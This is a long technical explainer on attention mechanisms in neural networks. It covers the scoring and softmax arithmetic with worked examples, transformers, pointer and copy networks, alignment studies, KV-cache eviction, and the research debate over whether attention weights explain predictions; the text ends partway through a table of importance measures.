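# Attention in neural networks: what it computes, whether it explains predictions, and how it is supervised

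## What an attention layer computes

Attention is a computation in neural networks that reduces a set of vectors to a single vector. It gives each vector a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1, and returns the weighted sum. The network learns during training how to set the weights, and it computes new ones for each input, so a word may get most of the weight in one sentence and almost none in the next. Machine translation researchers popularized the technique starting in 2014. It is now the core of the transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, and is also used in systems for images, audio and recommendation.

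Most of what happens inside a neural network is hard to interpret, but an attention layer produces one weight per word or image region, which seems to show how much that word or region mattered. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others. Many researchers have shaded each word or region of the input by its weight and presented the resulting heatmap as an explanation of the model's output. Others deny that the weights explain the output. In a separate line of work, researchers train the weights to match a target from outside the model, such as the words that a human annotator marked as decisive. Several of these arguments depend on small details of the arithmetic.

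### One vector for a whole sentence

The neural translation systems of 2014 had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one word at a time. Both worked on tokens, the units into which a program splits text. Tokens were whole words in these early systems and are often fragments of words today. Each token entered as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that the network had learned for it. The encoder was usually a recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and combines each one with the vector it computed at the previous step. The result is the hidden state at that position, a vector that represents the token along with information from other positions. At the end of the sentence, the encoder passed one fixed-length vector, typically its last hidden state, to the decoder, which had to produce the whole translation from it.

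Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used 8,000 numbers for this vector, regardless of sentence length. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found that the quality of translations made from a fixed-length vector dropped quickly as sentences grew longer. Their recurrent model scored 13.9 on test sentences of all lengths and 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words in BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. An older phrase-based system scored about the same on both sets (33.3 and 32.0). Cho and colleagues hypothesized that a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity to encode a long and complicated sentence. Another possible explanation is that the model had seen too few long sentences in training. Cho and colleagues had trained only on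 sentences of up to 30 words, and Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that few training corpora contain enough long sentences to learn from.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the single vector. Their encoder kept the hidden states of all positions, and the decoder computed a weighted sum of them, with new weights, before each output word. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, BLEU rose from 17.82 without attention to 26.75 with it. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still reached 21.50, higher than the fixed-vector model trained on sentences of up to 50, so a shortage of long training sentences cannot fully explain the fixed-vector model's lower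 score.

A fixed vector could still work well, though. Sutskever and colleagues scored 30.6 on the same test set with a single network that had no attention, after feeding it the source sentences backwards, and they saw no particular trouble with long sentences. Their network was much larger and had a bigger vocabulary, so the comparison is not evidence against attention either. The evidence from 2014 supports only the claim that, for networks of the modest size that Bahdanau and colleagues trained, keeping every position available worked much better than compressing the sentence.

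### Scores, weights and the weighted sum

In general, attention uses a query, keys and values, which are all vectors. The query represents the place that needs information, such as a decoder about to produce the next word. Each input position supplies a key and a value. The layer compares the key with the query to compute a weight, then passes on the value in proportion to that weight. In the model of Bahdanau and colleagues, the query is the decoder's previous hidden state, and the encoder's hidden states serve as both keys and values. Later designs compute keys and values separately.

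The layer first compares the query q with the key kᵢ of each position i and gets a number, the attention score eᵢ. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network for the comparison:

eᵢ = aᵀ tanh(W q + U kᵢ)

Here W and U are learned matrices, a is a learned vector, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. This is usually called the additive score because it adds the transformed query to the transformed key. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler scores. One is the dot product, q·kᵢ, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Another puts a learned matrix between the two vectors. They reported that these alternatives did better than the additive score. They also tried a score that depends only on the decoder's state and does not use the content of the source positions.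 Adding even this score to an English-to-German system raised BLEU from 14.0 to 16.8, which suggests that some of the early gains came from having the source positions available and not from matching the query to the keys.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, kept the dot product and divided it by the square root of d, the number of entries in the query and key:

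eᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

The division keeps scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so longer vectors would otherwise produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step into a region where it barely responds to small changes, which slows training. This would explain earlier results in which the unscaled dot product did worse than the additive score for long vectors. The dot product is also much faster than the additive score in practice because it can be computed with matrix multiplication. The scaled form is still widely used, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025).

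The softmax function then turns scores into attention weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and divides by the total:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The output of the layer is the sum of the value vectors vᵢ, each multiplied by its weight:

output = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Suppose there are three tokens, the queries and keys have 64 entries, and one query's dot products with the three keys are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. To keep the sums short, let the values have two entries each.

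| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| Second | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) |
| Third | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.090, 0.090) |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1 | | (0.755, 0.335) |

Without the division by 8, the first token would have received 0.9997 of the weight, the second 0.0003, and the third almost none. Vaswani and colleagues were concerned about the softmax saturating in this way.

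Some properties of the softmax affect how the weights can be interpreted or changed. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three weights. A token that scores one point higher than another always gets about 2.718 times the weight, as with 0.665 and 0.245. Because the weights must sum to 1, raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight, even if the other scores stay the same. A low weight therefore means that a token's score is low relative to the other scores in that input.

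A token's contribution to the output is its weight multiplied by its value. If the first token's value had been (0, 0), it would have contributed nothing, even with two thirds of the weight.

The layer has no target weights to match during training. Because every step above is smooth, the training procedure can compute how a small change in any parameter would affect the error on the task, and it adjusts the scoring parameters along with the rest of the network to reduce that error. In translation, the weights often fell on the source word that a human would have linked to the output word, and people began reading attention as a pointer because of this.

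### Attention inside a transformer

Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrent network and built a translation system almost entirely from attention layers. Some of these layers connect the decoder to the encoder, as earlier systems did, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder. The rest perform self-attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. A self-attention layer multiplies the current vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce that position's query, key and value. Every position then attends to every position, including itself, where "attends to" means only "gives weight to". A sentence of n tokens therefore yields an n × n table of weights, with one row for each query, and each row sums to 1.

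An attention layer can move information across any distance in a single step, while a recurrent network needs a step for every token in between. But a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so Vaswani and colleagues added numbers that encode each token's position to its vector before the first layer.

A single weighted sum blends everything it draws on into one average, so a transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel. These are called attention heads, and each has its own query, key and value matrices. The original design used vectors of 512 numbers and 8 heads that worked with 64 numbers each. The layer joins the 8 results end to end, and a learned output matrix combines them into one vector of 512 numbers. In each head, the query and key matrices determine where the weight goes, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves. Researchers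 who analyze heads therefore study a query–key circuit and a value–output circuit separately.

A small feed-forward network follows the attention step and processes each position separately, so attention is the only place in a transformer where information passes between positions. The original model stacked six such layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, with eight heads in each attention step. For one input sentence, the encoder therefore produces 48 tables of weights. The decoder adds 96 more, because each of its layers has both self-attention and attention to the encoder. "The attention weight on a word" therefore has no definite meaning unless one specifies the layer, the head and the query position, or a rule for combining all the weights.

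Each step has a residual connection, which adds the step's output to its input vector and then rescales the sum. Suppose the query in the example belonged to a token whose vector was (3, 1). Leaving aside the output matrix and the rescaling, the vector after the attention step is (3.755, 1.335). Most of this is the old vector, which never passed through the attention weights. The table of weights therefore doesn't show how much a token's old vector contributes to its next hidden state, and that contribution can be most of the total even when the token's weight on itself is very small.

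During training, the decoder receives the full correct translation as input, so without a restriction each position could copy the next word. The causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. If the example scores belonged to a query at the second position, the mask would exclude the third token and the weights would become 0.731, 0.269 and 0. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1. Language models that generate text one token at a time use this mask in all their self-attention layers, but encoders do not.

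### What a weight falls on

An attention layer assigns weights to hidden states, although heatmaps show those weights as shading on words. The 2014 encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues ran one recurrent network forwards through the sentence and another backwards, then joined the two hidden states at each position. They described the resulting vector as containing information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around that position. A weight of 0.665 on the first position therefore applies to this combined information, not to the first word alone.

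How much blending takes place depends on the encoder. The experiments in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which started much of the dispute over attention as explanation, mainly used text classifiers in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer sits on top. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also used an encoder that transforms each word's vector separately. Of the two, only this simpler model has attention weights that each apply to a single word, although the recurrent model also has just one attention layer and its heatmap looks the same.

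Transformers repeat the mixing at every layer. If the output in the three-token example belongs to the third position, the new hidden state there consists of 0.665 of the first token, 0.245 of the second and 0.090 of the third. Suppose a query in the next layer gives the third position a weight of 0.9. A heatmap of that layer would shade the third word darkly, but of the information that moves, 0.9 × 0.665 = 0.60 comes from the first token and only 0.9 × 0.090 = 0.08 from the third. This calculation leaves out the residual connection, which increases the third token's share by adding its own vector to the mix. The size of the increase depends on the vectors and can't be calculated from the attention weights alone.

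In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the mixing in BERT-Base, a 12-layer transformer encoder from 2018 that many studies of attention have used. Using 408 examples, they calculated how sensitive each hidden state is to a small change in each input token, then divided each sensitivity by the total over all the tokens to get each token's share in that hidden state. The median share of the token at the hidden state's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. The original token still stood out, since an equal split among the fifty-odd tokens in a typical example would have given each about 2%. It was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two, another token contributed more in 30% of cases.

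In the same study, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to input vectors, and in the last layer it still identified the right token 93% of the time. The test is easier than it sounds, because the map's output only had to be closer to the right token than to the others in the same input. The result is also compatible with the earlier finding, since a hidden state can remain identifiable with its original word while most of its content comes from elsewhere. Labeling a position with its word therefore usually gives the vector's origin correctly but may be quite wrong about its content. The percentages come from one fairly small model, and sensitivity to small changes is only one way to define a share, so the exact figures should not be assumed to hold for other transformers. The mixing itself follows from stacking attention layers, and Abnar and Zuidema (2020),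 in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, concluded from it that raw attention weights are unreliable as explanations.

### How far apart two sets of weights are

Much of the research on attention compares one set of weights with another, such as a model's own weights with a random shuffle of them or with a human's choice of words. Because the weights for one query are non-negative and sum to 1, they can be compared using any measure of distance between probability distributions. Three measures are common, and they differ enough to matter. The example weights p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and their reversal q = (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) illustrate the differences.

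Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the result:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This distance is the amount of weight that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 to 1. Here 0.575 has to move from the first token to the third, so the distance is 0.575.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights, using the weights in p for the average:

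KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In the example the log ratios are 2, 0 and −2, so the divergence is 0.665 × 2 − 0.090 × 2 = 1.150. KL divergence has no upper limit, and its value generally depends on which distribution comes first. Here both orders give the same value because q is p reversed. If q is replaced by equal weights of one third each, the divergence is 0.266 with p first and 0.309 with p second.

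Jensen–Shannon divergence repairs both defects. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2, and takes the mean of the results:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

For the example, m is (0.378, 0.245, 0.378) and the divergence is 0.248. The order of p and q makes no difference. The maximum is ln 2 = 0.693, which occurs when no position has weight in both distributions. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, including *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016), which concerns maps of where people look in an image. The maximum is then 1 and the example's divergence is 0.357, so a published figure means little unless the base is given. Jain and Wallace use total variation distance for the change in a model's predictions and Jensen–Shannon divergence for the change in its attention weights.

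The choice between KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence matters more when a distribution contains exact zeros. A softmax over finite scores never produces zeros, but masks do, and so do human annotations that mark only a few words. KL divergence from the example weights p to the masked weights q = (0.731, 0.269, 0) is infinite, because the third token has weight in p but none in q. In the opposite direction it is 0.094, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.032. For this reason, *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure what a model loses when it keeps only some positions and sets the other weights to zero. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) uses a generalised form of it to compare a student model's attention with that of a teacher whose input also includes the reference solution.

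None of these numbers depends on the value vectors. Reversing the weights would change the example layer's output from (0.755, 0.335) to (0.755, 0.910). The first entry stays the same even though more than half of the weight moves, because the value vectors of the first and third tokens have the same first entry.

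## Attention as a pointer to parts of the input

People who say that attention "points at" a word can mean different things. In some networks, the network selects a position in its input, and the attention weights are the output probabilities for each position. In most attention layers, a weight is a mixing coefficient, the proportion in which the layer blends a value vector into its sum. A weight may also be a clue, to a person or program examining the layer, that a word mattered. One weight can play several of these roles at once. For example, a translation heatmap displays mixing coefficients to a reader who takes them as clues. A weight's meaning follows from the way the network is built only when the weight is the output. Researchers have to test how good a clue it is, and in translation the result depended on the layer and even on the time step.

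### When the weight is the output

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, worked on geometric problems whose answer is a list of items from the input. One was to list the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that contains a given set of points in a plane. An ordinary decoder picks each output from a fixed vocabulary, so a network built for 50 points cannot handle 51. Vinyals and colleagues first tried ordinary attention on this problem. They saw the weights "pointing" at the correct answer in the input, which gave them the idea of using the weights as the answer.

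At each step, a pointer network scores every input point with the additive score of Bahdanau and colleagues and applies the softmax. An ordinary layer would now average the value vectors. The pointer network stops here and treats the weight as a probability:

P(next output is point j) = αⱼ

The weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are the network's probabilities for the next corner, so the first point is the most likely. The network then feeds the chosen point's coordinates back into the decoder and repeats until it produces an end marker. The number of possible outputs always equals the number of input points, so a single network can handle inputs of different sizes.

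The training data contain the correct hull, so every step has a correct position, and training raises the probability of that position. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) contrasts this kind of pointing with ordinary attention. Their implementations are almost the same, but each pointing step has a label, while an attention distribution is usually neither correct nor incorrect because the network only uses it for a later prediction.

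On sets of 50 points, the pointer network output exactly the right convex hull in 72.6% of test cases, compared with 38.9% for a network with ordinary attention and 1.9% for one with no attention. A pointer network trained on sets of 5 to 50 points also worked on larger sets, but its accuracy fell to 50.3% with 100 points and 1.3% with 500. Its mistakes were small, since even with 500 points its polygons covered 99.2% of the true hull's area.

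The weights in a pointer network necessarily show which point the network favours, but they don't explain the choice. Whether a point lies on the convex hull depends on where all the other points are, and that information reaches the decision through the hidden states without affecting the weights on those other points in any visible way.

### Copying words into a summary

A summary needs both words from the article and words that are not in it, and the summariser in *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) can produce both. The paper's baseline, a recurrent network with ordinary attention, could not produce names outside its 50,000-word vocabulary and often replaced rare words with common ones. In one summary it wrote that Nigeria's new president would "destabilize" the economy, apparently because it had trouble with the word "thwart" in the article.

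Their remedy was a gate, a number g between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the attention layer's output, the decoder's hidden state and the decoder's latest input word. The gate divides the probability between generating a word from the vocabulary and copying one from the article:

P(w) = g · P_vocab(w) + (1 − g) · Σ αᵢ, where the sum runs over the positions i at which the article has the word w

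Suppose the article has three tokens, "Thiem", "lost" and "Thiem", with the usual weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gate is 0.4, and "Thiem" is not in the vocabulary.

| Word | Total weight in the article | P_vocab | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiem | 0.755 | 0 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.755 = 0.453 |
| lost | 0.245 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.245 = 0.227 |
| defeated | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.120 |
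| All other words | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.200 |

The copying term works like a pointer network, except that it adds up the weights for all occurrences of a word, so the output does not show which "Thiem" the network copied. As in ordinary attention, the weights also mix the article's hidden states into the vector from which the network computes P_vocab and the gate. A weight therefore fixes part of the output by definition and affects the rest indirectly, and the gate determines the size of each part. If g were 0.95, the same weight of 0.755 would give "Thiem" a probability of only 0.038.

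The gate averaged about 0.53 by the end of training but 0.17 on test articles, where most of the probability therefore came from copying. See and colleagues think the difference arises because the model receives the reference summary word by word during training but has to rely on its own output at test time. The final model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for human summaries. Copying raised ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with a reference summary, from 31.33 to 36.44.

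The summaries still repeated themselves. To prevent this, See and colleagues kept a running total of the weight each article position had received, fed it into the attention score, and added a penalty for giving weight again to positions that already had some. Repetition almost disappeared, and ROUGE-1 rose to 39.53, though taking the article's first three sentences scored 40.34. The running total without the penalty brought no discernible improvement. Within the model, the method treats the weight a passage has received as a sign that the passage has already been summarised.

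### Translation heatmaps as word alignments

In translation, the output is a word in another language, so an attention weight cannot itself be the output. The interpretation of attention as a pointer had a precedent in older translation systems, which learned from word alignments, the links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. The standard tool for finding these alignments was GIZA++, a statistical program described in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models* (Och and Ney, 2003).

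Bahdanau and colleagues called their scoring network an "alignment model". They suggested reading each weight as the probability that the output word translates the corresponding source word, which makes the weighted sum an expected value over possible alignments. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, counted three uses of "attention" in their paper and more than twenty of "alignment". But neither the arithmetic nor the training required the weights to be alignment probabilities.

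Bahdanau and colleagues offered four heatmaps as evidence, with the English source words along one side and the French output words along the other. In one, the model translates "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the large weights fall on "Area" first, then "Economic", then "European". In another, it translates "the man" as "l'homme" and gives weight to both English words when it produces "l'". An alignment would link "l'" only to "the". Bahdanau and colleagues considered the model's version better because the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows. They may well be right, but their argument undermines the reading of weights as alignments, because if the model uses "man" to choose the article, its weights reflect context as well as translation. Li also points to a less favorable detail in the heatmaps, where the model links "said" about as strongly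 to a punctuation mark as to "dit".

Four heatmaps cannot show how often the reading is correct. The usual test is alignment error rate, or AER, which compares a set of proposed links A with links drawn by human annotators. Annotators mark some links as sure (S). A larger set, P, contains these and also the links they consider merely possible:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

The bars mean "number of links in". Suppose the annotators marked four sure links and one possible link, and a program proposes four links: two sure, one possible and one wrong. Then AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 0.375, or 37.5%. A program that proposes all four sure links and no wrong ones gets an AER of 0, whether or not it also proposes the possible link.

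To apply this to attention, researchers have the model produce the human reference translation instead of its own, since the annotated links belong to that translation. They then link each output word to the source word with the largest weight. This keeps only which word has the largest weight, so a weight of 0.34 in a nearly even spread counts as much as 0.99.

Luong and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on 508 English–German sentence pairs. Their attention models had alignment error rates between 34% and 39%, compared with 32% for the Berkeley Aligner, a statistical program. The model with the 39% rate ignores the content of the source positions when it computes its scores, so much of the agreement with human links may come simply from the two languages having similar word order. Combining eight models raised the translation score by 2.1 BLEU but did not improve on the best single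 model's alignment error rate.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared two German-to-English systems by alignment error rate (AER), where lower is better. In one system, the decoder also received its own previous output vector, which includes the result of the previous attention step. That system had an AER of 37%, compared with 60% for the other system and 31% for the word aligner GIZA++. It also translated better than the other system.

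The pattern did not hold when Ghader and Monz separated the output words by part of speech. The distance between the whole set of attention weights and the human links was almost twice as large for verbs as for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs more accurately. Larger distances tended to accompany worse predictions for nouns but had little relation to prediction quality for verbs. Ghader and Monz concluded that the system needs other parts of the sentence to translate a verb. That is plausible, since a verb's translation often depends on its subject and object, but a weak correlation doesn't establish it. Verbs might also be easier to guess from the words already translated, in which case the distribution of attention would matter little.

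### Weights that fall one word away

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the attention of recurrent translation systems with word links from fast-align, a separate statistical program, in six translation directions. In five of them, the word with the largest attention weight was the linked word in 72.5% to 78.0% of cases, but from German to English the figure was 14.9%. In a sample heatmap, every large weight appeared to be off by one position, although the system translated well. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation for this and had seen the same divergence with other training data.

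One possible explanation is timing. A decoder computes its weights before it chooses word i, when the last word it has received is word i − 1. The query may therefore represent the previous word better than the next one. Luong and colleagues had already allowed for this in a footnote. When the score compared the decoder's state with the source, they assigned each set of weights to the word the decoder had just received.

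Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, tested the idea on transformers. They read the weights for each word one step later, when that word had become the decoder's input. To choose a layer without using human links, they trained a second model in the opposite direction and took the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best. Both methods below take the average over a layer's heads and combine the alignments from the two directions.

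| Method | German–English AER | French–English AER | Romanian–English AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights read when the word is produced | 28.1% | 16.0% | 30.9% |
| Weights read one step later | 17.9% | 6.6% | 23.9% |
| GIZA++ | 17.8% | 6.1% | 26.0% |

So transformer attention contains alignments about as good as those of the standard tool, but they are easy to miss. When Chen and colleagues averaged the weights over all layers, the German–English error rate rose to 45.5% for the later reading and 39.8% for the earlier one, so the shift did harm unless they also picked the right layer. Their result does not fully settle the earlier puzzle, because Koehn and Knowles used recurrent networks, and a delay that affects every decoder would not by itself explain why only one of six directions was off.

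The better alignments come from weights that the decoder computes after it has produced a word, so those weights cannot have helped it choose that word. They show which source word corresponds to the output, which can differ from what led the model to produce it. AER measures only correspondence. Chen and colleagues also aligned words by masking each source word in turn and measuring how much the prediction changed, which is closer to a test of influence. Masking had a worse AER, 34.4% for German–English. That doesn't make it a worse measure of influence, because human annotators link words that translate each other and don't mark the context that a model may need.

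Some researchers responded to the mismatches by training the weights to follow alignments. Others kept using the weights as they were for tasks where an approximate clue is enough.

### Programs that act on the weights

An early use of attention was to replace unknown words in machine translation. When a system produced the placeholder for a word outside its vocabulary, a program found the source word with the largest weight and inserted that word or its dictionary translation. Luong and colleagues raised the score of their best single model from 19.0 to 20.9 BLEU this way. The task suited attention because the missing words were often names, and attention tends to follow alignment more closely for nouns than for other words. The program also needed only the location of the largest weight, and a wrong guess replaced a placeholder that was already useless.

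Current language models use attention weights as clues to which tokens they can delete to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key–value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step, and this cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. The usual way to limit it, according to *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), is to set a budget of K tokens, give every token an importance score, and delete all but the K highest-scoring tokens. Many methods compute the score from attention weights. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) explains that H2O and Scissorhands add up the attention each token has received so far. After the model has read the prompt, SnapKV and PyramidKV use the average weight each token received from the last few queries.

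This assumes, first, that a token with a small weight contributes little. In the three-token example, deleting the third token has the same effect as masking it and changes the output only modestly, from (0.755, 0.335) to (0.731, 0.269). But if the third token's value had been (10, 10) instead of (1, 1), the output before deletion would have been (1.565, 1.145), and deleting the token would have removed most of it, even though the token has only 9% of the weight. Some methods now include the value vectors in the score for this reason, although according to *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* most still rely mainly on the weights.

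It also assumes that later queries will attend to the same tokens as recent ones. A heatmap only has to describe one step, but a deleted token is unavailable at every later step. *Cache What Lasts* (2025) warns that a distracting passage can make a model overlook a token for a while, so that the program deletes it before the model needs it. *G-KV* (2025) also finds the weights from a single group of recent queries insufficient, and combines them with earlier scores that fade over time. *Beyond Mean Attention* (2026) points out that the tokens with the highest average weight are often near-duplicates, so a small cache fills up with copies of one passage and loses the rest of the evidence. This problem would remain even if every weight perfectly measured its own token's importance. The paper's score therefore takes into account how much a token's weight varies across recent queries and how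 similar the token is to those already kept.

Another approach is to learn which tokens will be useful. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) reports that a model using such learned scores can match or even exceed its full-cache performance on long texts and images, with much less memory. A smaller cache can help because deleting irrelevant tokens frees their weight for the relevant ones. If this explanation is right, the full model was giving weight to tokens that made its answers worse, so a token's weight shows that the model used it but not that it was useful.

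The weights can also help find the source of an answer. When a model answers a question from several documents in its prompt, a program can add up the weights from the answer's tokens to each passage and return the passage with the largest total. This assumes that the hidden states in a passage still mainly hold that passage's content and that the chosen heads carry content. Some heads, known as retrieval heads, retrieve text from earlier in the prompt, but many others put large weights on the first token or on punctuation regardless of what the text is about. The method also favors long passages because they have more tokens to add up. The translation results suggest that the choice of layer and time step could matter as much here as it did for Chen and colleagues.

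A program can use the same totals to flag unsupported text. It compares how much weight a sentence's tokens give to the supplied documents with how much they give to the text the model has already written, and flags the sentence if the documents' share is low. This assumes that a model gives less weight to its sources when it makes something up, but it may also do so when it doesn't need them. Li describes a finding by Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) that translation models rely mostly on their own previous words in the middle of a set phrase such as "ladies and gentlemen", and that the weights on the source then often fall on the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker. Such a phrase could trigger a false alarm. The program could also miss an error, since a model can misstate a passage to which it gives nearly all its weight.

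A developer can reduce both errors by training a small classifier on the attention weights from each head, using sentences that people have labeled as supported or unsupported. The classifier only needs a pattern in the weights that correlates with unsupported text, so it can work even if no single weight explains why the model wrote the sentence.

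## What it takes for attention weights to explain a prediction

Whether attention weights can explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and much of the dispute over attention comes from researchers applying different standards. A program that flags unsupported text only needs attention weights that correlate with errors, but someone who asks why a model turned down a loan application needs to know what produced the decision.

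### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithful explanations, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Earlier work had often confused the two.

Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a program trained on human-written justifications to write a short justification for each of a model's predictions. The results will probably sound reasonable, but they need not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Attention weights can have the same defect. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on gender-biased data, so that the predictions relied heavily on words such as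 pronouns. A penalty during training discouraged the models from giving those words attention weight. The models still used the words, but the heatmaps no longer showed it, which misled people into thinking the models were unbiased.

Bibal and colleagues point out that the model itself is the extreme case of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. A printout of every parameter and arithmetic step would be complete, but nobody could follow it. In a more ordinary case, a model might base its prediction on a full stop, and most readers would assume that a heatmap shading only the full stop was broken.

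Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

### Whether an explanation helps people

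Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its users achieve a goal, as a third quality. Utility is also separate from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps shade random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps more and make better decisions, even though the heatmaps had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

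Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations improve people's trust in an image classifier. They randomly assigned 180 people from their university's psychology subject pool to nine groups. Every group saw bird photographs with the classifier's predictions. Five groups also saw maps that highlighted important regions of each photograph, and a different method produced each group's maps. Three groups got other kinds of explanation, such as how much a concept like stripes had counted or what change to the image would have changed the prediction. The last group got no explanations. Participants then judged which images the classifier would get right.

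The groups with maps did not differ significantly from the group without explanations, while the groups with concept-based and counterfactual explanations did significantly better than those with maps. Akula and Zhu give no figures for these comparisons, but they report ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. The average usefulness rating was between 1.5 and 2.1 for the five kinds of map and between 6.1 and 7.4 for the other explanations. Ratings of confidence, understandability, accuracy and consistency did not differ significantly.

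Akula and Zhu's conclusion that attention cannot be an explanation goes well beyond this evidence. They use "attention map" for any highlighting of important regions, and none of their five methods displays attention weights. The classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer. They also chose the task because they believed such maps were faithful there, so the study did not test faithfulness. A faithful map could easily leave a beginner no better at predicting when a bird classifier will fail.

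### Three claims in one heatmap

Jain and Wallace open with a heatmap of a negative movie review in which the word "waste" is dark. A reader could take the dark shading to mean that the attention layer gave the hidden state at "waste" a large weight in its sum, that this hidden state mattered to the prediction, or that the word itself mattered to the prediction.

Only the claim about the sum follows from the arithmetic. Replying to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) defend attention as a form of partial transparency because it gives an easily understood weighting of hidden states.

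A hidden state's effect on the prediction also depends on its value vector and on what the rest of the network does with the weighted sum. In the three-token example, the weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the values were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the classifier reads only the second entry of the output, which is 0.335. The second token contributes 0.245 of this, the third contributes 0.090, and the first contributes nothing, although it has about two thirds of the weight.

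The claim about the word also requires the hidden state at "waste" to represent mainly that word, but a recurrent encoder may have mixed in much of the rest of the review. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing is the main problem with heatmaps for recurrent models. Their argument is about this claim, that words with high weights are responsible for the output.

### Measures of importance

"Mattered" is still vague. In the example above, the first token adds nothing to the number the classifier reads, but masking it would raise that number from 0.335 to 1, because its weight would shift to the other two tokens. Researchers have defined "mattered" precisely in several ways. The examples below suppose that a classifier gives the movie review a 0.99 probability of being negative and that a heatmap highlights "waste" and "time".

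| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient importance | How fast the output changes as one input word's representation varies slightly | A change of 0.01 in the input for "waste" moves the probability by 0.002, so the importance is 0.2 |
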